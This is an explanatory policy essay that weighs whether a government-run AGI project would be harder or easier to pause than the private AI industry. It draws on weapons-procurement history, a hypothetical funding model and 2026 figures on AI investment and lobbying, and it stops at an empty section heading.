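# Would a state AGI project be harder or easier to restrain than a private AI industry?

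## What a state AGI project is, and what restraining AI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In the United States, a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build it with private money. Since 2024, several writers and one official commission have proposed that the federal government take over that work or start its own project. In a state AGI project, a government directs and largely pays for the effort to build AGI, whether or not companies do the work.

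People disagree about whether a state AGI project would be harder or easier to restrain than the private industry. Some expect it to create a constituency of agencies, contractors, workers and legislators who gain from the programme and would resist any halt. Others reply that private capital already pays for a larger lobby than any agency could muster. Still others think a single project under one chain of command would be the easiest to stop, because one order would be enough. The United States has never had a state AGI project, so the evidence has to come from older government programmes and from what companies and officials did in 2026. Part of the disagreement also arises because people use "state project" and "restrain" to mean different things.

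The term "AGI" is itself loosely defined. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China, set a high bar for it in 2024. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the Commission, restates its definition as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These two standards don't fit together well, because a system that matches people is some way short of one that beats the best specialist at everything. The second is closer to what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. A promise to stop "before AGI" would therefore apply at different times depending on which standard was used. Luong adds that the Chinese term usually translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI,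 without equating it to human intelligence.

American official vocabulary has since become less precise. Hindustan Times reported that an executive order of 29 September 2026 adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so a federal task force with those words in its title may work on fraud cases rather than AGI.

### Where the proposal comes from

The most detailed early account of a state AGI project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI laboratory. He presents the project mainly as a forecast. He expects officials to conclude around 2026 or 2027, as models improve, that AI is a decisive military technology. By 2027 or 2028, he expects some form of government project to be under way, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move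 to a secure site.

He also argues that this would be the least bad outcome. He thinks private companies cannot stop Chinese intelligence from stealing their models' weights (the parameters learned in training). He does not want a chief executive to hold sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. And he expects competing companies to find it hard to slow down for safety, even if some would like to. He admits he is not confident that a government would handle any of this well. He also has a stake in the forecast, as his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) describes him as the recent founder of an investment firm focused on AGI.

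Situational Awareness uses nuclear imagery to describe its project but leaves much of the work in private hands. The laboratories merge "voluntarily" (the inverted commas are Aschenbrenner's), and their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He suggests a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the big cloud-computing providers as one option. He expects the companies to return to developing civilian uses independently once the dangerous period has passed. He concedes in a footnote that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, so his project would be more privatised than anything of comparable destructive power.

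The idea gained official backing in November 2024, when the Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the first of its 32 recommendations that year, as MeriTalk reported. The Manhattan Project was the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, but the Commission's proposal was more modest than the name suggests. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts, with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project a "DX" rating, the top priority class in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders ahead of others. Rinko (2024), in *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*, described the plan as a partnership between the public and private sectors. Commissioner Jacob Helberg suggested quicker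 permits for data centres as an example of such a partnership, according to ThePrint.

The Commission only advises, and it has a hawkish reputation. A year later, its first recommendation was instead a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its latest report, released on 18 November 2026, made 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identified AI, chips and data security as the main themes. The Manhattan comparison has also been criticized. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

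Aschenbrenner and the Commission both proposed the project as a way to develop AGI faster. The Commission explicitly wanted to race. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a large enough lead over China that it could give up some of it to be more cautious. Neither proposed the project as a way to restrain AI, so anyone who now favours it because it would be easy to pause is relying on a side effect.

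### Three forms

Proposals for a state project differ most in what they would do with the existing AI companies. That choice determines how much of the private industry would still be training models and lobbying if someone wanted to halt AI development.

In a merged project, which is Aschenbrenner's version, the leading laboratories combine under government direction, and in principle only one organisation in the country trains frontier models, the most capable of their time. Outright public ownership would be a stronger variant. Ackerman (2026) demanded it in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that such a weapon cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Some people in the industry have sympathy for the idea. According to Futurism, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought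 this unlikely on the current trajectory.

A parallel programme adds a public effort alongside the companies and leaves them alone. The nearest existing example is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research. Several developers have pledged it computing power worth $2.4 billion, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column arguing that the mission should concentrate on curing cancer. The mission is not an AGI project, because its purpose is scientific research, but it shows how a parallel programme could be arranged. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* cites another precedent, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that expanded public control over hydroelectric power. Kim reports that advocates want the government to play a similar role in managing computing capacity, electricity and data.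 The Commission's 2024 recommendation probably belongs near this group too, since its contracts would make the government a very large customer of the AI companies without replacing them.

In soft nationalisation, the government gains control gradually through contracts, rules, shareholdings and orders, without a founding act or outright ownership. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists instruments that Washington already uses in other industries. The federal government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that can carry a veto over major corporate decisions. It also reportedly takes part of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue in exchange for permission to export. Whether such measures add up to a state AGI project is a matter of degree, but the government would have to set the direction of the work and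 pay for most of it, and at present it does neither. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both political control and public ownership, and describes demands for them as a feature of every major technological revolution.

These forms can overlap, and one can turn into another. A parallel programme could absorb the companies in a crisis, and a merged project run through contractors might look much like soft nationalisation from the inside. An argument about restraint that holds for one form may fail for another, so it helps to check which form a claim is about.

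### Where the United States stands

As of December 2026 the United States has no state AGI project, only a committee called the "Super Intelligence Force". On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will coordinate the federal effort on AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff. Days earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

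The Force has 120 days to write a report on subjects including AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times. Its reported charter also raises the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its reported remit does not include training models or ordering a company to stop. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

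On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to support Clayton's group, as ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported. The task force, which will not build AI either, coordinates criminal and civil cases over AI misuse. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* adds that it will advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

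Some of the people best placed to run a state project do not want one. On 16 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was asked whether the government should take ownership stakes in the big AI companies. "I hope not," he said, and BOL News reported his view that the administration should neither nationalise them nor own them in part. He suggested that companies could voluntarily pause certain developments while they worked to understand the risks. Michael has since become one of three vice chairs of the Super Intelligence Force, and his opposition suggests that the Force is not the start of a state project. It does not rule one out, because presidents overrule officials and Trump had reportedly discussed government stakes in AI firms with the industry.

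### Five acts of restraint

Restraint means any limit on AI development that the builders would not otherwise observe. A company that stops entirely for its own reasons is not being restrained, though the case is less clear if it stops to avoid being ordered to. Restraints vary greatly in severity, and most arguments about whether a state project "could be stopped" do not specify which kind is meant. It helps to distinguish five kinds.

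- Blocking a release: the model exists, and the authorities keep it from the public. Anthropic, on Ackerman's hostile account, wants regulators to do this when a model threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic is a near relative.
- Pausing one training run: a temporary stop, with work expected to resume. In Situational Awareness officials with ambiguous safety measurements in front of them debate whether to delay the next run by three months.
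- Halting all frontier training in the country: every developer stops at once. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked for roughly this in November 2026 when she called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.
- Keeping a halt for years: the stop outlasts the alarm that caused it, and probably the president who ordered it. Ansari's further demand, a ban on artificial superintelligence, would need this.
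- Joining a verified agreement: the United States and China, say, both stop training above a set scale and let inspectors check each other's data centres.

Whether state or private AI is easier to restrain can depend on which of these is meant. One can consistently believe that a state project would be easier to pause for three months but harder to keep stopped for ten years.

Releases may be easier to restrain in private industry, because a commercial launch is public and regulators can anticipate it. A secret defence project might never release anything. The equivalent step would be an agency starting to use a new model, and the government that built the model would decide whether that happens.

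Stopping a single training run is the smallest form of restraint, and a company can do it alone, but it is deterred by knowing that its rivals will carry on. A merged project has an advantage here because it has no domestic rivals, though it still has foreign ones. In Aschenbrenner's example, officials are weighing a three-month delay just after receiving intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

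The difficulty of a national halt depends heavily on the form of the project. A merged project is one organisation, while the private industry is several companies, each with its own lawyers. A parallel programme could be the hardest to halt, because the government would have to stop its own programme as well as the companies.

Over several years, how easy it is to order a halt matters much less, because whoever can stop the work with a signature can restart it the same way. Whether the halt lasts then depends on who wants the work restarted, how badly they want it, and how much influence they have. The dispute over constituencies bears most directly on this question.

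A government that runs its country's only AGI project can bind that project by signing an international agreement, while a government with a private industry must also find the legal means to hold its companies to the terms. But inspectors would need to enter sites that a defence project has strong reasons to keep closed. The nonproliferation regime in Situational Awareness does not solve this problem, because the American-led project would continue while other countries gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted restrictions in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits.

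## The case that a state project would be harder to stop

People who think a state AGI project would be hard to stop rely mainly on the history of American weapons programmes. When the government funds a large project, many people come to depend on the money, including some in the offices that would have to agree to a halt. A lasting halt would have to survive a new budget fight every year, and contractors who had lost work would press to get it back.

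President Dwight Eisenhower gave the best-known version of this worry in his January 1961 farewell address. He noted that the country spent more each year on military security than all its corporations earned in net income, and had never before had both an immense military establishment and a large arms industry. He thought the country needed both, but he warned, in the passage that *The Military-Industrial Complex* reprints, against "the acquisition of unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by what he called the military-industrial complex. "Unsought" allows for influence that nobody planned, which arises because so many people earn their living from the same budget.

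Democrats in Congress pushed Eisenhower to buy more bombers, missiles and nuclear submarines after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, according to Sean Savage's encyclopedia entry on the *Military-Industrial Complex*. Two of the most outspoken were Stuart Symington of Missouri, where McDonnell built aircraft, and Henry Jackson of Washington, where Boeing did. Eisenhower thought the extra weapons unnecessary, but even his record as commander of the Allied armies in Europe did not quiet the demands.

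### How a programme gains defenders

Writers on defence often call the resulting arrangement an iron triangle. CounterPunch's *Gravy train* (2021) credits the defence analyst Gordon Adams with introducing the term for the ties between the military services, the companies that supply them and the congressional committees that approve the money. According to the publisher's summary, Adams's book examined seven contractors, including Boeing, Northrop and General Dynamics, and traced their influence through their Washington offices, campaign contributions, hiring of government staff and seats on federal advisory committees. The triangle is stable because each party can give another what it wants. The services award contracts, the companies provide jobs and campaign money, and the committees renew the budget.

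A new programme has none of these supporters at first. It starts with an agency that has a mission and a first budget, which the agency can get most easily by asking for little. Franklin Spinney (1990), then a Pentagon analyst, used the term "front loading" for providing seed money for a programme while playing down its later cost. He argued that the Pentagon's five-year plans made this easy because planners assumed that total budgets would grow faster than before, that most of the growth would go to new weapons, and that each weapon would become cheaper to build. On those assumptions almost any number of programmes could fit into the plan, and they already existed by the time the money fell short.

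Spinney thought complex technology was especially easy to front-load, because nobody can be sure what it will cost or how well it will work, so optimistic estimates are hard to disprove. AGI's cost and performance are even harder to predict than a bomber's. An agency could ask Congress for one data centre and one training run, and put off the question of whether the next run needs ten times as much computing power. POGO's *Sleepwalking Into Nuclear Arms Race With Russia* treats the trillion-dollar estimate for modernising American nuclear forces as an example of the same tactic, a deliberately low opening figure.

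The next step is to make the programme politically hard to cancel. Spinney called this "political engineering" and defined it as "spreading dollars, jobs, and profits to as many important congressional districts as possible". His main example is the roughly $60 billion B-2 stealth bomber programme. In July 1989 some members of Congress began to organise against it. Northrop, the main contractor, responded by releasing previously classified figures, which showed tens of thousands of jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars in profit at risk across 46 states and 383 of the 435 congressional districts. Ron Dellums, who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, complained that the bomber was being "shopped like a piece of meat".

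Legislators then have local reasons to protect the programme, and they can usually offer national ones in public. *Politics and Defense Capabilities*, a 2014 article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, identifies three that recur when politicians alter the Pentagon's plans: future markets, national security and the health of the defence industry. A senator could use all three to defend a data centre. A programme can also win this protection when its work is concentrated in a few places. James Kurth, a political scientist, notes in another encyclopedia entry on the *Military-Industrial Complex* that many big contractors clustered in California and Texas. Representatives from such places often joined the armed services committees, where they could do the most for their local firms.

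Funding one weapon also creates pressure to fund the next. Kurth (1972), in *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement*, called this the "follow-on imperative". As a production line nears the end of an order, the company risks idle factories and redundancies, and the government risks losing a supplier it may need again. A new contract for a similar weapon solves both problems. Kurth also described a "bail-out imperative", under which the government supports producers in financial trouble.

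The follow-on imperative might arise more often in an AGI project than in an aircraft programme. When a training run ends, the agency has a large stock of chips that will be out of date within a few years and a research team that other employers would like to hire. The obvious use for both is a larger run. The pressure to continue would therefore be strongest between runs, which is also the natural time to pause and examine what the last run produced.

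Finally, the agency that runs a programme produces much of the evidence on which others judge it. Spinney, who had watched this from inside, wrote that reports passed through so many hands on their way up that bad news and dissent dropped out. He also blamed the executive branch's monopoly on assessing foreign threats. In his judgement, the bomber gap of the 1950s and the missile gap of the 1960s turned out to be false or absurd, but both brought in large sums while people believed them. The nuclear weapons laboratories had a similar conflict of interest, because they advised presidents on a test ban that would limit their own work. The officials of an AGI project would know more than anyone else in government about how dangerous their models were and how far ahead of China they stood, but their jobs would depend on both assessments.

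### Counting who loses

Suppose Congress creates an AGI project called Meridian and gives it $100 billion a year. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) gives that figure as the present-day equivalent, as a share of the economy, of annual spending on either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme. It is far less than the trillions of dollars discussed in *Situational Awareness*.

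This estimate leaves out an assumed $40 billion for chips, many of them made abroad. The contractors spend the other $60 billion in the United States. If every $250,000 supports one job for a year, Meridian supports 240,000 jobs. Its contractors place the work in 42 states and 330 House districts, fewer of each than Northrop claimed for the B-2.

| Who depends on Meridian | Jobs | After a three-month pause in training | After a permanent halt |
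|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | 4,000 | Keep their jobs and review the last model | Lose the agency's main purpose |
| Researchers and engineers | 16,000 | Keep their jobs but fall behind schedule | Mostly have to leave |
| Builders of data centres and power plants | 120,000 | Carry on building | Lose their jobs as sites close |
| Workers at suppliers | 100,000 | Carry on filling orders | Lose their jobs unless other customers appear |

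On average, each of the 330 districts has about 730 jobs at stake. That gives 330 representatives and 84 senators a local reason to keep Meridian going. Overriding a president's veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so these members could in principle keep the programme funded against a president's wishes. Some would not vote that way, because they feared AGI or cared more about the deficit or party loyalty. But shareholders, lenders and towns that had counted on the tax revenue would also want the work to continue.

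The people who would gain from a halt are harder to organise than those who would lose. Ending Meridian would save each of the country's roughly 340 million residents about $290 a year. It might also avert a catastrophe, but that benefit is uncertain and would be shared by everyone alive. A welder about to lose her job has a much more definite reason to call her representative.

The table also shows that the argument applies mainly to long halts. Almost nobody loses a job in a three-month pause, so the welders and their representatives have little reason to fight it. Even in a long halt, this constituency may care more about the contracts than about AGI. Kurth observed that the American military services have generally wanted to buy new weapons without being eager to use them. By analogy, Congress might meet much less resistance if it banned frontier training but kept paying for the data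 centres, perhaps for medical or climate research. However, all the computing power would still be there for whoever wanted to restart training.

### Secrecy, missing rivals and a race

The argument so far would apply to almost any large government programme. A state AGI project would probably also be secret, and it might be the only one in the country. Both conditions would make its faults harder to discover.

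Classification limits who can criticise a programme with any authority. An outside scientist who has never seen the test results can only speculate, and an insider who publishes them risks prison. Spinney described how the Pentagon extended special secrecy rules to weapons development in the 1980s, which led to rapid growth in "black programs" that few people could examine. He thought the secrecy hid more from Americans than from foreign spies, who probably had the plans anyway. Secrecy can apparently be selective too, since the B-2 figures became public just when their release helped the contractor.

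Secrecy might instead make the public more suspicious. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, think a secret, military and centralised project would be the surest way to make Americans distrust AI. They compare AI with nuclear power, which lost public trust partly because of its association with weapons and then spread much more slowly. They want AI to spread, so they see this as a reason to avoid secrecy. A suspicious public could help someone who wants the option of a halt, but suspicion is a weak basis for stopping a programme when nobody outside it can say what is wrong.

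They prefer an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. It would fund AI education, energy supply, help for small businesses and safety research, and outsiders could inspect it much more easily. But it would send money to schools, power companies and local offices across the country. By Spinney's logic, that would give it a broader constituency than a secret project on a few guarded sites, even though nobody intended this.

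A merged project would remove another source of criticism. At present, a laboratory's competitors employ people who understand its work and have a commercial interest in finding its faults. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that a single project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. The project would also lose the motive to look safer than its rivals. Teams inside it would still compete, and so have some reason to report each other's mistakes, but their leaders would all answer to the same director.

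Hadshar and Davidson most want AI developers to be able to slow down in the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the dangers become extreme and safety research is most useful. They argue that slowing down at that point might be politically harder if the United States had centralised its AI work in order to beat China. This could be true even if centralising had given the country a larger lead, because the public and Congress would have heard for years that the project existed to win. The director of a programme like the one the Commission proposed, with racing as its stated purpose, would find it awkward to tell Congress that the programme should stop.

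Hadshar and Davidson also give an argument on the other side in the same note. Pooling the country's computing power could speed up American work and increase the lead over China, which would leave more time to pause later. They don't know which effect would be larger. China might centralise too, or try harder to steal the models, and bureaucracy might slow the American project down. Forethought labels the document a rough note in which it has less confidence than usual, and Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

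The note's best guess is that a state project would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power and make a coup easier. The difficulty of pausing is one consideration among several. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10 percent, and acknowledges that a higher figure might change the balance. It therefore supports the modest claim that founding a project to win a race could make it harder to slow, though nobody has measured by how much.

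### How well the argument holds up

The record of weapons programmes is less one-sided than Spinney's language suggests, and one of his own examples counts against his thesis. In December 1982 John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, announced that it was "too late" to stop the expansion to 600 ships because he and his colleagues had front-loaded the budget. But Congress appropriated $286 billion for defence in 1987, against a planned $401 billion, and by 1990 the Navy was planning for 488 ships.

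Congress and the Pentagon rarely cancelled a weapons programme outright. Spinney counted one major cancellation between 1983 and 1987, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed on performance. Savage's entry lists the same gun, under the name Divad, among the weapons that an iron triangle kept alive, so even a standard example of the theory was cancelled. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney reviewed six aircraft programmes and ended none. He cut the planned number of B-2s by 43 percent, but this reduced the total cost by only 19 percent because each aircraft became more expensive.

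If an AGI project followed this pattern, it would run late and over budget but keep going. That might satisfy people who only want AI to develop more slowly, but not those who want training to stop at a certain level of capability, because the project would still pass that level eventually.

Other scholars doubt that local money decides as much as Spinney thought. *Weapons Under Fire* (1997) examines government decisions on a sample of major weapons and rejects the claim that pork-barrel spending was both pervasive and decisive. *The Many Lines of Defense* finds that companies, services and legislators often have conflicting interests and that the balance among them shifts, with no unified complex dictating the result. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (1984), Kurth tested his own theory on the major weapons decisions of three presidencies and found that it explained many but not all of them.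 The programme to put several warheads on one missile, for example, fitted strategic and bureaucratic explanations better.

By the late 1990s Kurth thought the complex had lost much of its force. Military spending had fallen from about 10 percent of national output for much of the Cold War to less than 3 percent. The government had also let Grumman, a major contractor, cease to be an independent firm, which the follow-on imperative should have prevented. The constituency could probably protect individual programmes while the Soviet threat lasted, but not maintain the old level of spending afterwards. An AGI project would therefore be most secure while Americans feared China.

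Private industries acquire defenders in much the same way. IBW21's *The Best Government Money Can Buy* applies the same triangle to drug companies, oil companies and banks. AI companies already lobby for themselves, and they can promise jobs to a district without the Pentagon's help. Even in defence, the company often does the most to keep a programme going, and it can override the preferences of the government department that is its customer. The Nation's *Lockheed Martin’s Herculean Efforts to Profit From Defense Spending* cites scholars of lobbying who found that Lockheed kept its C-130 transport aircraft in regular production from the 1970s although no administration had asked Congress for it. Congress reportedly bought fifty for every one requested.

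Government ownership doesn't seem to create the problem either. According to CSBA's *Defense Industrial Base* (2011), government arsenals made almost all of the Army's ordnance from 1812 until the Second World War. Private companies took over most weapons production because the arsenals could not meet wartime demand. Kurth dates the permanent military-industrial complex to the 1950s, when several private aerospace companies came to depend entirely on military contracts. Large manufacturers such as Ford and General Motors had gone back to civilian markets after the war. Public facilities also have defenders, and military bases have long been notoriously hard to close, but public facilities don't contribute to election campaigns.

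How hard the laboratories would resist a halt to a state AGI project would therefore depend partly on whether they had kept their commercial customers. A company that could return to selling software would fight less hard for its government contract than one with nothing else to sell, but it would have more reason to resist a halt that also covered commercial models.

Most of the steps in the argument can also happen at a private company, which can underestimate its costs, spread its sites around the country, befriend legislators and start a new training run because its chips would otherwise sit idle. Public funding does change some incentives. Private investors may withdraw when they stop expecting a profit, whereas an agency can continue as long as Congress funds it. But Congress has to approve that money every year, which gives opponents a regular chance to cut it. To stop a privately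 funded company, opponents would normally need a new law or an existing legal power that covered the case.

A state project would have much more control over information than a company. Companies have trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, but only a government can classify its results and prosecute people who reveal them. A government that builds AGI also gives up some of its independence as a regulator, because the officials who judge the danger answer to the same president as those who run the project. If the government merged the private laboratories into its project, it would also lose the experts outside it. A parallel programme would leave those experts in the private laboratories, where they could still criticise the government's models if they were allowed to see them.

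Congress could limit some of this when it founds a project. Spinney proposed that Congress publish the Pentagon's five-year plan, put every official witness under oath and make its own assessment of foreign threats every two years. He also wanted an independent evaluation board inside the Pentagon, with members serving ten-year terms and barred from later jobs with contractors. These proposals could all be adapted to an AGI project, though publishing details would be the hardest to secure, because the project's managers could cite the risk of Chinese theft whenever Congress asked for more openness.

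## The case that private AI companies already form the larger lobby

Private investors may already be funding a larger lobby for AI development than the one people fear a state project would create. If so, declining to start a state project would not avoid the problem. Anyone who wanted to halt AI development today would face companies that spend several times as much each year as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their height.

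Private AI companies and their backers clearly have more money at stake than a state project's contractors would, but it is less clear whether they can turn that money into political power. In 2026 a few phone calls from technology leaders were apparently enough to change a presidential order, but the industry lost its most expensive general-election race.

### What the companies spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect combined capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the forecasts they gave with their third-quarter results. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In January the four had planned a little over $640 billion. Amazon and Alphabet have each added about $20 billion since then. Microsoft cut its July forecast by $5 billion, but only because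 outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

The four companies spend nearly six times as large a share of US GDP as either the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. Forbes Croatia's *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a, približava se razini* (2026) equates spending of $650–800 billion with 2 to 2.5 percent of US GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The middle of the companies' range, $730 billion, is 2.3 percent of that. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives 0.4 percent of GDP for the peak years of both the Manhattan Project (1946) and Apollo (1966).

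| Programme | Share of US GDP | Same share of a $32 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4 percent | About $130 billion |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4 percent | About $130 billion |
| Meridian, the imaginary state project | 0.3 percent | $100 billion |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | 2.3 percent | $730 billion |

The comparison isn't exact. The companies' total covers all their capital spending worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the parent company's $79 billion. But the total leaves out wages and running costs, which the government figures include, as well as spending by Oracle and the AI laboratories. A narrower estimate from the research firm TS Lombard, cited by Forbes Croatia, covers only AI and data-centre investment in the United States and still comes to about 2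 percent of GDP, or five times the historical peaks.

The gap will probably widen. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects $10.3 trillion of American investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows down.

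### Who would lose from a pause

Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres out of their own profits, and the losses from a pause would have fallen mainly on their shareholders. They have now turned to outside funding to keep growing. In the first nine months of 2026 the four spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, almost as much as the $498 billion their operations brought in, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

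Van Nieuwerburgh describes how data centres are financed. Developers, property trusts and infrastructure funds put up capital for them and lease them to the technology companies. Banks and private credit funds lend against those leases, and some of the loans end up in securities that other investors buy. The technology companies also borrow directly: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Pension funds also hold technology shares and bonds, so a fall in their value would affect people who have never thought about AI policy.

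Suppliers have an even more direct interest. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus goes on computing equipment, so chipmakers would lose the most from a halt to construction. Builders would lose contracts, and utilities would lose customers for whom they are adding power plants and lines. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. The companies that signed those contracts with Alphabet are counting on it to keep building.

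A rough count of jobs gives a similar result. If the four companies spent a third of their $730 billion on buildings and power equipment, all of it in the United States, that spending would create about 970,000 jobs at Meridian's assumed $250,000 a job, compared with Meridian's 240,000. The true number is probably lower, because the companies also build abroad, but it would have to be much lower to change the ranking.

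How much these people would lose depends on what the government stopped. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus stood idle for three months. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that such a campus costs $41 billion, including about $27 billion for computing equipment. If the equipment lasts six years, as Alphabet generally assumes for its servers, its value falls by about $4.6 billion a year, or $1.1 billion in three months. The owner would lose that $1.1 billion without getting any use from the equipment, and would still owe interest or rent.

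A pause in training alone would do much less damage, because the owner could use the same chips to run existing models for paying customers. Investors would therefore have far more reason to fight a limit on construction or sales than a short pause in frontier training. The difference would shrink if the pause lasted several years, because lenders financed these sites expecting demand to keep growing, and it might not if the models stopped improving.

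The industry has some allies it didn't have to recruit, because the wider economy benefits from its spending. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing by about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year. Asianet Newsable's *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast* quotes his warning that it "can unwind at a similar pace". The collapse of telecoms investment in the early 2000s contributed to a mild recession, and the collapse of housing made the recession after 2007 much worse.

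Slok was worried about disappointing demand, but a government ban could cut investment just as abruptly. Investment is also raising the current growth figures. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualised growth at 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter, and attributed the improvement mainly to investment and government spending. A president who ordered a long halt would risk a recession, which gives even legislators with no data centre in their district a reason to hesitate.

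Some investors might not mind a slower race, though. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's figures. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. Alphabet's shares lost more than 12 percent in the first session after its latest results, LaC News24 reported. A shareholder who thinks the companies are overspending might welcome a rule that made them all spend less at once, but Nvidia's shareholders presumably would not.

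### What they spend on lobbying

A large stake doesn't always come with a large lobby, so the size of the AI companies' stake isn't enough to show how much influence they have. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a "blank check" for the Manhattan Project in February 1944, although they knew almost nothing about it. The project had no public supporters because hardly anyone knew it existed.

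Private AI companies spend little on lobbying for their size. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company. Its capital spending that quarter was $34.9 billion, or about $5,900 for every dollar of lobbying.

The AI specialists spend less but are catching up. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 61 percent from a year earlier. The companies' headline figures add up to $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of a definition of lobbying from tax law, while the other two use the one in the lobbying statute.

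Nvidia's lobbying spending has grown most strikingly, from $640,000 in all of 2024 to $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026. Google and Microsoft, which built their Washington offices long ago, spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

The companies mostly lobby on narrower matters than a halt to frontier training. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Anthropic contacted officials about subjects including children's online safety, export controls and a bill that would make data-centre developers pay for their own electricity. OpenAI's subjects included copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information with each other. Their current spending is weak evidence of what they would spend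 if Congress came close to ordering a halt. They could afford to spend a hundred times as much, and they would have good reason to, with hundreds of billions of dollars at risk.

### What the industry has won and lost in Washington

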